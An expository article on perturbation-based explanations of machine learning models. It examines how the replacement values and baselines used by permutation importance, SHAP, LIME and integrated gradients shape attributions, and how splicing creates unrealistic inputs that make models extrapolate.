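# Replaced feature values and unrealistic inputs in perturbation-based explanations of machine learning models

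## How perturbation explanations use replaced feature values

A machine learning model makes a prediction from a set of input features, such as the columns of a loan application, the pixels of a photograph or the words of a film review. If the model is a deep neural network or combines a few hundred decision trees, nobody can tell from its parameters why it made a particular prediction. Feature attribution is a very common way to address this problem. It gives each feature a number for how much that feature contributed to one prediction or, in the global version, to the model's accuracy over a whole dataset.

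Perturbation-based explanations measure how much features matter by changing some of them, running the model again and seeing how far the output moves. Much of their appeal is that they require only the ability to run the model many times, not knowledge of its internals. The idea is much older than machine learning. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace it to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference" and to what psychologists call a subtractive counterfactual, in which a person judges whether something mattered by imagining the same situation without it. For a model, though, it is not obvious what removing a feature means.

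### Why a feature cannot simply be left out

Most models cannot run with a feature missing. A network with twelve input units needs twelve numbers, so a program that removes one feature must put another value in its place. Suppose a credit score is twice the applicant's income minus three times the debt. Crossing out the debt term gives the same score as setting the debt to zero, so the applicant is scored as someone who owes nothing, which is favourable information. A word can be deleted from a sentence without a replacement, but the model then processes the result as a different sentence.

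Instead of replacing a feature's values, some methods train a second model without the feature, under names such as feature ablation or leave-one-covariate-out. The second model may have learned to rely on other features that carry the same information, so these methods compare two models rather than examine one. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) calls the loss from refitting without a feature "algorithm reliance" and the degree to which one fixed model depends on the feature "model reliance". The computation needed for retraining also grows quickly if the method needs every subset of the features, since twelve features already have 4,096 subsets.

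So anyone who wants to explain the model at hand keeps it fixed and fills the gap with a replacement value.

### The generic procedure

Most perturbation-based explanations then go through the same steps:

1. Choose which features to keep and which to remove.
2. Put replacement values where the removed features were. The result, part real and part filled in, is the counterfactual input.
3. Run the model on it.
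4. Compare the output with the output for the original input, or for another counterfactual input that keeps one more feature.
5. Repeat for other choices of features, or other rows of data, and combine the differences into one score per feature.

*Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 existing methods all work by removing features and differ in only three respects: how they remove features, which model behaviour they analyse (one prediction, the error on one prediction, or the error over a dataset), and how they summarise the results. The three choices are independent, so even the combinations that nobody had yet proposed are workable methods. Many methods that their inventors presented as distinct share two of the three choices.

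Permutation importance is perhaps the simplest member. Shuffle one column of the dataset, so that every row receives some other row's value for that feature, and measure how much worse the model gets. With $n$ rows $x_i$, true answers $y_i$ and a loss function $L$, the importance of feature $j$ is

$$PI_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big),$$

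where $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is row $i$ with its $j$-th value taken from the shuffled column. The original version, from Leo Breiman's work on random forests in 2001, shuffled inputs to each tree separately; shuffling the inputs to the model as a whole, as *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* does, makes the measure usable for anything. For a linear regression fitted by least squares the formula gives a very sane answer. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) contains a proof that, with squared error, the importance averaged over shuffles is twice the squared coefficient times the variance of the feature.

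Partial dependence plots use the same substitution but draw a curve. They set one feature to a chosen value in every row of the dataset, average the predictions, and repeat for a range of values:

$$PD_j(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(z, x_{i,-j}),$$

where $x_{i,-j}$ stands for the rest of row $i$. There is no single score here unless the reader makes one, for instance from the height of the curve.

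Occlusion explains one prediction of an image classifier by sliding a patch of fixed colour across the image. The attribution of each region is the original output $f(x)$ minus the output with that region covered. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes random combinations of features and fits a small linear model to the resulting outputs, giving more weight to combinations that stay close to the original input. The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions.

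SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, borrows its summary from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had worked out a way to divide a joint profit among players. The features are the players. Write $v(S)$ for the value function, that is, the rule that gives the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ count as known. With $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

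$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $D$ is the set of all features and $|S|$ the number of features in $S$. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins those already present. The fraction in front is the probability that, if the features arrive in random order, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution over all orders of arrival. There are $2^d$ subsets to evaluate, so practical versions such as KernelSHAP sample them, whereas occlusion needs only one extra run per patch.

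The case for the Shapley value rests on a theorem, which shows that it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. Among these are that the attributions add up to the whole difference to be explained and that a player who never changes the outcome gets nothing. But the theorem applies to a given $v$ and doesn't specify how to build $v$ from a trained model. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, counted several incompatible ways of doing so and concluded that their different results make the uniqueness claim meaningless. This conclusion is harsh on the theorem, which is correct, but it is a fair criticism of the habit of citing the theorem as though it settled which attributions to report.

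### What goes in the gap

The common replacement values are these:

- **Zero.** Occlusion is the usual example. In many image formats zero is a black pixel; in a table it may be a perfectly ordinary entry, or an impossible one.
- **The mean**, or some other default such as the median of a column or a grey pixel. LIME on images takes a default of this kind.
- **A blur.** Some image methods smooth the region instead of covering it. Fine detail disappears, but, as Covert and colleagues point out, a large object such as a mountain survives the blur, so the feature is not wholly gone.
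- **A mask token**, for text. Many language models have a special symbol that stands for a hidden word. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared it with the alternatives, which include deleting the word, replacing its internal vector with zeros, and blocking the model's attention to it.
- **Another row's value.** Permutation importance works this way, and so does KernelSHAP, which averages over many rows of a background dataset. It draws them without regard to the kept features (a marginal value function), where a conditional value function would draw only values that fit the kept ones.

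For a categorical feature in tabular data, LIME draws the replacement from the categories other than the row's own, so the replacement still depends on the original value. Covert and colleagues do not count this as full removal either.

*Explaining by Removing*, by Covert and colleagues, tested how much the choice of replacement values affects explanations of a tree-based model. The model used 12 features from census records to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, and its predictions for 256 people were explained with every combination of six removal strategies and five summary methods. Replacing removed values with a default (the mean or the most frequent category) or with uniform random draws gave attributions very different from those of the remaining strategies. Drawing values from other rows gave nearly the same result whether the removed values came together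 from one row or separately from several. *Explaining by Removing* interprets this agreement as a sign that the features in this dataset depend on each other only weakly, or that the model ignores the dependence, so the agreement may well not carry over to other data.

### The replacement value defines the question

The choice of replacement value determines what an importance score measures, because a feature is important to a prediction only in comparison with an input that has something else in its place. Hase and colleagues observe that papers often present importance scores without mentioning these counterfactual inputs, even though every score depends on one. Their larger complaint is that attributions can be "socially misaligned", meaning that they communicate something other than what people take them to mean.

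A model small enough to check by hand shows how much hangs on this. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, and explain its output at $(2, 3)$, which is 6. As the value function take the one Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley, where every removed feature gets its value from one fixed input, the baseline. With two features there are four inputs to run:

| Features kept | Input with baseline (0, 0) | Output | Input with baseline (1, 1) | Output |
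|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| $x_1$ only | (2, 0) | 0 | (2, 1) | 2 |
| $x_2$ only | (0, 3) | 0 | (1, 3) | 3 |
| both | (2, 3) | 6 | (2, 3) | 6 |

With the baseline $(0, 0)$, introducing $x_1$ first changes nothing, and introducing it second raises the output from 0 to 6, so its average contribution is 3. The same calculation gives 3 for $x_2$. With the baseline $(1, 1)$, $x_1$ adds 1 when introduced first (from 1 to 2) and 3 when introduced second (from 3 to 6), which averages to 2. The contributions of $x_2$ are 2 and 4, which average to 3.

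So the attributions are 3 and 3 with the baseline $(0,0)$, and 2 and 3 with the baseline $(1,1)$. Both pairs are correct, but they divide up different quantities. The first pair adds up to $f(2,3) - f(0,0) = 6$, and the second to $f(2,3) - f(1,1) = 5$. A third baseline, $(0,2)$, gives 5 and 1, which makes $x_1$ look far more important than $x_2$. Shapley values are not the only attributions that depend on the baseline. Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, gives 6 and 6 with a baseline of zeros, and 3 and 4 with a baseline of ones.

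The attributions in the example depend on the baseline even when every input is realistic. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary independently, that each takes every value between 0 and 5 equally often, and that the model was trained on many examples of each. Then every input in the table is as realistic as $(2, 3)$, and the model is right about all of them, but the attributions still change with the baseline. Unrealistic inputs are an additional problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) makes the same point with the same function at $(1, 1)$. It uses integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's slope along a straight line from baseline to input. The baseline $(0, 0)$ gives one half to each feature, while the baseline $(1, 0)$ gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. The paper says the two results "answer different comparison questions".

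### Is there a neutral baseline?

For a product, one is a reasonable candidate for a value that represents an absent factor, because multiplying by one changes nothing. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026), a method for computing Shapley values in models built from products, offers the option of counting absent factors as one. In the example above, this gives the baseline $(1, 1)$. But justifying this choice requires knowing the model's formula, and a user who knew the formula would have little need for the attribution.

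*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that the choice among zero, mean and median can change the attributions fundamentally. Zero is especially arbitrary when it is only a code for a category. In a linear model, a feature's Baseline Shapley value is its coefficient times the feature's distance from the baseline. If women are coded as 0 and men as 1, and the baseline is all zeros, a woman's gender gets an attribution of zero. If the codes are swapped and the model is refitted, her prediction stays the same, but the attribution for her gender becomes minus the old coefficient. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) discusses a case of this kind and shows that a mean baseline removes the dependence on coding. With a mean baseline, however, a person of exactly average height gets an attribution of zero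 for height, no matter how heavily the model relies on it.

With a single baseline, any feature that already has the baseline's value receives no attribution, since replacing it changes nothing. Covert and colleagues encountered this problem with a network that classifies handwritten digits. A four differs from a nine largely in the empty space at its top, but the pixels there are black, so they could not receive any attribution when black was the replacement value.

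The usual remedy is to average over many baselines. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that marginal Shapley values over a background dataset are exactly the average of the single-baseline values, with each row used as a baseline. This differs from using the average row as the baseline, except in linear models. For the product at $(2, 3)$, the background rows $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$ give 1.5 and 2.5 on average, while their mean, $(1, 1)$, gave 2 and 3. Averaging reduces the blind spot, because some rows will differ from the input. The explanation is still a comparison, now with a population that somebody has to choose.

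*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives a toy example in which the choice of replacement values changes an attribution fivefold. A moving company's model recommends every male applicant and no female applicants, and ignores everything else. In the data, 90% of applicants are men. For a male applicant, KernelSHAP gives the feature "male" an attribution of 0.10, because the average recommendation in the data is 0.9. An older method, IME, gives 0.50 because it draws replacement values uniformly, so half of the comparison applicants are women. The model discriminates totally in both cases, so a reader who takes the size of the attribution as the strength of the discrimination will be badly misled by the smaller number, even though it correctly explains why this man scored higher than the average applicant.

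Merrick and Taly therefore treat every attribution as a contrastive explanation, which explains a prediction relative to stated reference inputs, and recommend choosing those inputs to suit the question. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the default question as "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the model's average output, and points out that there may be no input whose output is the average. The removal company's model returns only 0 or 1, so no real or possible applicant scores the average of 0.9.

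## How replacement produces unrealistic inputs

A counterfactual input can be unrealistic even if every value in it is ordinary. Suppose a hospital's records have one column for gender and another for pregnancy, and an analyst computes the permutation importance of pregnancy. Men and pregnant patients are both common in the records, but pregnant men are absent. Shuffling the pregnancy column moves the entry "pregnant" to random rows, so if half the patients are men, the model has to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), an early version of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, gives this example.

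This happens because features in real data depend on each other. Write $x_S$ for the kept features and $x_{\bar S}$ for the removed ones. Real rows follow the joint distribution $p(x_S, x_{\bar S})$. If the replacement values come from other rows, chosen without regard to the kept values, the counterfactual inputs follow

$$p(x_S)\,p(x_{\bar S})$$

instead. The two distributions are the same only if the kept features, as a group, are independent of the removed ones. Dependence within a group does no harm as long as the replacement values come together from one row. Someone who removes all of a patient's blood pressure readings at once, and takes the replacements from one other patient, still has readings that fit each other. But Shapley values require every subset of the features, so for any two dependent features there are subsets that keep one and replace the other.

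Hooker and Mentch plot the effect of permutation on two features that range from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.9. The real points lie close to the diagonal of a square. The permuted points fill the whole square, including the corners, where a random forest trained on the real points has almost no training data.

### Support, density and the data manifold

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs that can occur. Density measures the probability per unit of volume around a point, so it separates common inputs from rare ones within the support. The data manifold is a surface on or near which the data lie, and it has fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a curve on a page.

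Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, explain why there should be such a surface. Suppose that $d$ hidden variables $z_1, \dots, z_d$ generate the $n$ observed features, with $d$ smaller than $n$:

$$x_i = g_i(z_1, \dots, z_d;\, \epsilon_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, n,$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is noise. If the noise is small, an input can only change realistically when the hidden variables change, which leaves $d$ directions in which it can move. The data therefore lie on a $d$-dimensional surface, and every input on the surface satisfies $n - d$ constraints of the form

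$$\Psi_k(x_1, \dots, x_n) = 0.$$

Spliced inputs, which combine kept values with values from other rows, generally violate these constraints.

In a table with weight, height and body mass index, the first two features determine the third, because the index is weight divided by the square of height. A person who weighs 80 kg and is 1.80 m tall has an index of 24.7. If a height of 1.55 m from another row replaces the original height, the index should be 33.3, but the input still contains 24.7, so no real person could have this combination of values.

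Few datasets obey an exact formula like this one, but many come close. Frye and colleagues use records of abalone, a shellfish, whose features include four weights and three lengths, all tightly correlated, so animals with long shells do not have tiny weights. A splice can still satisfy the constraints by luck, for example if the other row belongs to an animal of nearly the same size. With noisier features, the constraints hold only approximately, and how unrealistic an input is becomes a matter of degree.

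### Two correlated features

Suppose two features are normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. The model's input is $(1.5, 1.5)$, and an explanation method keeps the first value and replaces the second.

One way to measure how unusual the result is, the squared Mahalanobis distance, counts distance from the mean in units that allow for the spread and correlation of the data:

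$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu) = \frac{x_1^2 - 2\rho x_1 x_2 + x_2^2}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix and $\rho$ the correlation. The right-hand form applies to this example. For normal data $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features, and with two features the share of data at least as extreme as a given point is exactly $e^{-D^2/2}$. Elfadaly, Garthwaite and Crawford (2016), in *On point estimation of the abnormality of a Mahalanobis index*, describe the same calculation in neuropsychology, where the share expresses how abnormal a patient's set of test scores is.

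| Second value | Input | $D^2$ | Share of data at least as extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.4 | 31% |
| conditional mean | (1.5, 1.35) | 2.25 | 32% |
| overall mean | (1.5, 0) | 11.8 | 0.3% |
| taken from another row | (1.5, −1.5) | 45 | 2 in 10 billion |

A second value of −1.5 is ordinary on its own, since about 7% of rows have one that low or lower. Combined with a first value of 1.5, however, it produces an input so unusual that only about one row in 8 billion would be as extreme. Even using the overall mean as the replacement gives an input more extreme than 99.7% of the data.

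The formula becomes easier to read when rearranged as

$$D^2 = x_1^2 + \frac{(x_2 - \rho x_1)^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The first term depends only on the kept value, so replacement doesn't change it. The second term grows with the square of the gap between the replacement and the conditional mean, $\rho x_1 = 1.35$. Among rows with a first value of 1.5, the second value has a standard deviation of 0.44, so a replacement of zero is about three standard deviations below the mean, and a replacement of −1.5 is more than six below. Replacing the value with its conditional mean makes the input slightly more typical than the real one.

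Shuffling often produces inputs like the one in the last row of the table. If an analyst shuffles the whole second column, about a quarter of the resulting points fall outside the ellipse that contains 99.9% of the real data. How extreme these inputs are depends heavily on how strongly the features are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the input $(1.5, -1.5)$ has a $D^2$ of 9, and about 1% of the data are at least as extreme.

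### Impossible, rare and unfamiliar inputs

All the inputs in the table are within the support, because a normal distribution has positive density everywhere. The pregnant man, by contrast, is meant as an example of an impossible input. Papers on explanation often use "unrealistic", "off-manifold" and "out-of-distribution" interchangeably, which conflates problems that have different causes.

Some combinations of feature values cannot occur. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) distinguishes physically impossible combinations, such as a systolic blood pressure below the diastolic, from logically impossible ones, such as a birth date after graduation. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) adds the examples of a person who lives in both Idaho and Los Angeles County and a patient whose minimum oxygen saturation is higher than their average.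 The model returns a number for such an input, but there is no true outcome to compare it with, and collecting more data would not supply one. A program cannot always recognise these cases from the numbers alone, because doing so can require knowing what the columns mean. For example, a pregnant man is impossible if the column records biological sex but only uncommon if it records gender identity.

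Other combinations are possible but rare. Mase and colleagues give the example of a criminal defendant with the youngest age in the data and the largest number of prior arrests. They also permute the well-known Boston housing dataset and get districts with both high crime and many large lots, which they call improbable but not logically impossible. Such cases have, or could have, a true outcome, and the model may predict it correctly. The model had few or no similar examples to learn from, but a larger training set might contain some.

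An input may also be unfamiliar because it contains a symbol that was absent from training. Hase and colleagues define an out-of-distribution input as one not drawn from the model's training data, or from its fine-tuning data if it was trained further for a particular task. Their main example is the mask token. Masking three words in a film review adds no false information about the film, so the result is neither a rare review nor an impossible one. In their extreme case, an analyst fine-tunes a language model to judge the sentiment of single words and then replaces the word with a mask. The input is then always a lone mask token, which never appeared in the fine-tuning data. More training can make the mask familiar to the model, but it can't fix an input that describes an impossible patient.

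The categories of unrealistic input overlap. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, object that blurring, greying out or adding noise to a region often produces unrealistic images. A photograph of a dog with a grey square over its head is possible, since somebody could hold a card in front of the dog, but a classifier's training data will contain few such images. An impossible value can also be common in the training data. If a hospital enters a missing blood pressure as 0, that value appears many times in the records used to train a model, though no living patient has a blood pressure of 0.

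### Averages and blends

Replacing a value with an average can produce an unrealistic input. If pregnancy is coded as 0 or 1 and 3% of patients are pregnant, mean replacement gives a patient a pregnancy status of 0.03.

The problem is worse when the data form separate clusters. Frye and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 20 features, which are all near 0 in half the rows and all near 1 in the other half. The average row has a value of 0.5 for every feature. In one version of the dataset, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, so each of these values is ten standard deviations from both cluster centers.

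Taking values from other rows fails in a different way. Half of those rows belong to the opposite cluster, so the result mixes zeros and ones. Frye and colleagues trained a model to detect outliers, which they defined as rows whose first five features disagree with the remaining fifteen, and found that splicing itself "fabricates outliers". A conditional mean works well here if the method keeps at least one feature, because a single value is enough to identify the cluster. If the method keeps no features, the mean is 0.5 again.

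Blends also arise along the straight line that integrated gradients follows from the baseline to the input. For an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of feature $i$ as

$$IG_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In practice, a program computes the derivative, which is the model's slope in the direction of feature $i$, at 20 to 300 points between the baseline ($\alpha = 0$) and the input ($\alpha = 1$) and averages the results. The points in between are blends of the baseline and the input, so when the baseline is a black image, they are darker copies of the photograph. For text, the blends lie between the vectors that represent words inside the model, and they generally don't correspond to any word.

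Sundararajan and colleagues saw unrealistic inputs as a reason to prefer their method. They speculated that the mixtures of input and baseline values in a Shapley calculation could be unlike anything in training and so distort the attributions. The example of the correlated features gives their concern some support. The straight line from the baseline $(0, 0)$ to $(1.5, 1.5)$ follows the diagonal, and $D^2$ never rises above 2.4 along it. A Shapley calculation must also evaluate the model at $(1.5, 0)$ and $(0, 1.5)$, where $D^2$ is 11.8.

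But a straight line between two points stays among the data only if the data have no bends or gaps along it. Between two clusters, the line crosses a region with no data. For the person with the body mass index of 24.7, a baseline of zeros puts the halfway point at 40 kg, 0.90 m and an index of 12.3, although that weight and height give an index of 49.4.

Several later methods therefore replace the line with another path:

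- *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) trains a second network to learn the surface on which the images lie, then follows the shortest route along that surface.
- *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) reacts to the model's slopes instead. For one photograph it shows that the output barely changes over the last 70% of the line from black, while the slopes for individual pixels remain large and can add noise to the attributions. *FRInGe* (2026) describes its remedy as a path that moves first along features with small slopes.
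- *FRInGe* itself plans the path in terms of the model's output probabilities and then finds inputs to match.

Sundararajan and colleagues show that the attributions from any such path sum to the same total, $f(x) - f(x')$, so a correct total is not evidence that the path was sensible.

### Measuring distance from the data

The Mahalanobis distance gave a clear ranking in the example because the data were normal and the covariance was known. It assumes that the data form one elliptical cloud. In the dataset with two clusters, the row of 0.5s is at the mean, so its distance is zero and it counts as the most typical input, though no real row is near it. Estimation adds further error. Elfadaly and colleagues find in simulations that the usual ways of converting a sample distance into a share of the population are biased even for normal data. They also cite causal inference research reporting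 that the distance performs poorly with more than eight variables or when the data are not normal. Etherington (2019), in *Mahalanobis distances and ecological niche modelling*, traces an error in the conversion through the ecological literature and into popular software.

Another approach draws a boundary around the observed points. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. *Ecological niche and potential distribution of Anopheles arabiensis in Africa in 2050*, a study of where a mosquito species can live, compares the hull of a sample with the true boundary, which is known because the sample is artificial. The hull leaves out some conditions inside the true boundary and includes some outside it. A convex hull would also include the gap between two clusters.

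Estimating the density can reveal gaps in the data, but it requires a second model, which has the least data to fit in the sparse regions it is meant to detect. Someone must also choose a density threshold below which an input counts as unrealistic. The result also depends on the scale used for each feature, because the density of income and the density of its logarithm can rank the same two people in opposite orders.

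A replaced value can also be close to the data but impossible. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, plot two features that range from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.95. They shuffle only the part of one feature that the other does not predict. The new points stay much closer to the data than after ordinary shuffling, but some have values outside the range from 0 to 1. If the feature is a proportion, a value such as 1.02 is impossible.

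None of these geometric measures is very natural for text, so Hase and colleagues use the model itself. They remove words in different ways and treat greater robustness to one way of removing them as a sign that the resulting inputs are less out-of-distribution. This measures what is unfamiliar to a particular model, which is often what matters. But accuracy can also drop because useful words are missing, so the measure is better suited to comparing ways of removing the same words than to judging one altered sentence.

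Mase and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable way to locate the exact boundary of a distribution's support. They avoid the problem by computing attributions only from observed rows.

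## What models predict at unrealistic inputs

Training fits a model to the training examples and puts no direct constraint on its output anywhere else. Suppose that two features have the same value in every row of a dataset, and that the outcome equals that value. Every function of the form

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + c\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

then fits the data perfectly, whatever the number $c$, because the bracket is zero for every real row. At the unrealistic input $(0.9, 0.1)$ the output is 0.9 if $c = 0$, 0.1 if $c = -1$ and 80.9 if $c = 100$. No test on real rows can tell these models apart, but their permutation importances differ enormously. With $c = 0$, shuffling $x_2$ changes nothing, and with $c = 100$ it ruins the predictions.

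Real features are rarely identical, so the data usually narrow the choice somewhat. A model's predictions in regions without data then depend on the kind of model, the amount of data and the details of training.

### A simulation with a known answer

For most unrealistic inputs nobody can say what the right output would be. Hooker and Mentch got round this by generating their own data from a linear formula with ten features:

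$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \epsilon.$$

Each feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise $\epsilon$ has a standard deviation of 0.1. The features are independent except for $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose correlation is adjustable. The formula gives a correct outcome for any combination of values, including a high $x_1$ with a low $x_2$, which almost never occurs in the data when the correlation is 0.9.

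Hooker and Mentch trained three models on 2,000 observations: a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, a neural network with one layer of 20 hidden units, and an ordinary linear regression. They shuffled each column in turn, ranked the features from 1 (least important) to 10, and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations. For a model that had learned the formula exactly, the importance of a feature would depend only on its coefficient:

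| Feature | Coefficient | Increase in mean squared error | Correct rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_6$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_7$ | 0.5 | 0.042 | 2 |
| $x_8$ | 0.8 | 0.107 | 3 |
| $x_1$ to $x_5$ | 1 | 0.167 | 4 to 8, tied |
| $x_9$ | 1.2 | 0.240 | 9 |
| $x_{10}$ | 1.5 | 0.375 | 10 |

With no correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$, all three models gave this ranking, including the tie. With a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, whose coefficient is larger. The linear regression kept the correct order. The formula was the same throughout, so the extra importance must come from what the forest and the network had learned. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, the later version by Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, uses the same test case, and Borgonovo and colleagues describe the result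 the same way.

More data reduces the error but does not always remove it. In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8, so that both should rank below $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, even a weak correlation lifted the pair above those three features. Larger samples removed this error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. In that case, the average rank of $x_1$ and $x_2$ never fell below 5, while the correct value is 4 because the pair ties with $x_8$ for ranks 3 to 5.

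All of this had been observed before 2019. Hooker and Mentch cite simulation studies from 2007 onwards in which permutation importance overstated the importance of correlated features in random forests. They remark that the problem has been rediscovered periodically, but that this does not seem to have reduced the use of the method. They add the explanation that the shuffled rows force the model to extrapolate.

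### Why the linear regression ranks correctly

The linear regression owes its correct ranking to the theorem for least squares, by which permutation importance is on average twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variance. The proof is short. For a single row, write $f(x)$ for the original prediction and $f(x^\pi)$ for the prediction after shuffling feature $j$. The increase in squared error is

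$$\big(y - f(x^\pi)\big)^2 - \big(y - f(x)\big)^2 = \big(f(x) - f(x^\pi)\big)^2 + 2\big(y - f(x)\big)\big(f(x) - f(x^\pi)\big).$$

The residuals of a least-squares fit, $y - f(x)$, sum to zero and have no correlation with any feature, so the last term vanishes when summed over all the rows and averaged over shuffles. In the remaining term, all the features except $j$ cancel because the model only adds them up, which leaves $\hat\beta_j^2 (x_j - x_j^\pi)^2$, where $\hat\beta_j$ is the fitted coefficient. The average squared difference between two randomly chosen values of a feature is twice the feature's variance, which gives the result.

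The formula does not include the correlation between features. The same theorem covers partial dependence plots. For a linear regression, these plots are straight lines with slope $\hat\beta_j$, and so are the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which trace the prediction for a single row as one feature changes.

But the regression extrapolates as far as the forest does. Its predictions in the empty corners are right because the true relationship is linear there too, which isn't guaranteed in real data. The theorem concerns the fitted coefficients, which may themselves be poor estimates. Hooker and Mentch deliberately kept the noise small to make the effect clearer, and with 2,000 observations the coefficient of $x_1$ has a standard error of only about 0.02. With 200 observations and ten times the noise, it would be about 0.5, because the correlation makes the effects of $x_1$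 and $x_2$ hard to separate. A regression fitted to such data could easily rank the two features wrongly too.

### How a forest fills an empty corner

Hooker and Mentch use an even simpler case to show what goes wrong in a forest. The outcome is $y = x_1 + \epsilon$, so $x_2$ has no effect, but the two features have a correlation of 0.9. They trained forests on 200 points and repeated this 100 times.

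A decision tree divides the input space into rectangles, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome of the training rows in each leaf:

$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i y_i, \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} 1/|L(x)| & \text{if row } i \text{ is in the same leaf as } x, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $|L(x)|$ is the number of training rows in the leaf that contains $x$. Every leaf has to contain some training rows. A leaf that covers an empty corner of the square must therefore stretch as far as the diagonal, where the data lie.

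A tree's prediction in the corner where $x_1$ is low and $x_2$ is high depends on the shape of the leaf that covers it. A tall, narrow leaf can extend there from the bottom left, where the rows have a low $x_1$ and low outcomes, so the prediction is about right. A wide, flat leaf can extend there from the top right, where the rows have a high $x_1$ and high outcomes, so the prediction is badly wrong. Wide leaves arise because trees split on $x_2$, which has no effect of its own but predicts the outcome well because it is correlated with $x_1$. Random forests also usually allow each split to use only a random selection of the features, which often leaves out $x_1$.

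Suppose a row has the values $(0.1, 0.1)$ and shuffling changes the second to 0.9. The correct prediction is still 0.1. If two thirds of the trees cover the new point with a tall leaf and predict 0.1, and the rest cover it with a wide leaf and predict 0.9, the forest predicts 0.37. The squared error for this row rises from about zero to 0.07, and permutation importance assigns the increase to $x_2$.

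In the plots by Hooker and Mentch, lines of equal prediction are vertical among the data, as they should be if only $x_1$ matters, and diagonal elsewhere. Hooker and Mentch explain this using "potential nearest neighbours", the training rows that could share a leaf with a given point. When the data fill the square evenly, these rows are all close to the point. For a point in an empty corner, almost any row along the diagonal qualifies, including rows whose values are far from the original row's in both features. The forest's predictions in the corner depend on $x_2$, so the score fairly describes the forest but misrepresents the process that produced the data.

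This explains how an irrelevant feature gains importance from a relevant one, but in the ten-feature simulation $x_1$ and $x_2$ matter equally and both gain, for which Hooker and Mentch point to a further effect. Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise and fall together, their combined influence on the outcome is stronger than that of any independent feature with the same coefficient, so the trees split on one or the other more often. More splits make the predictions less flat near the ends of the range, where a forest tends to understate a feature's effect. The flattening remains for the independent features, so they look less important by comparison.

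### Neural networks and regressions with interactions

A forest trained on one sample fills the corners in much the same way as a forest trained on another. Neural networks are less predictable. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data from the two-feature example and found that their predictions differed more and more from one another with distance from the data. They suspect something like the wild oscillation of high-degree polynomials outside the range to which they were fitted. Such instability raises permutation importance even if the networks are right on average. If $t$ is the correct output at a shuffled input, the expected squared error across networks is

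$$E\big[(\hat f - t)^2\big] = \big(E[\hat f] - t\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat f),$$

and the variance is never negative, so fluctuations in either direction count as importance.

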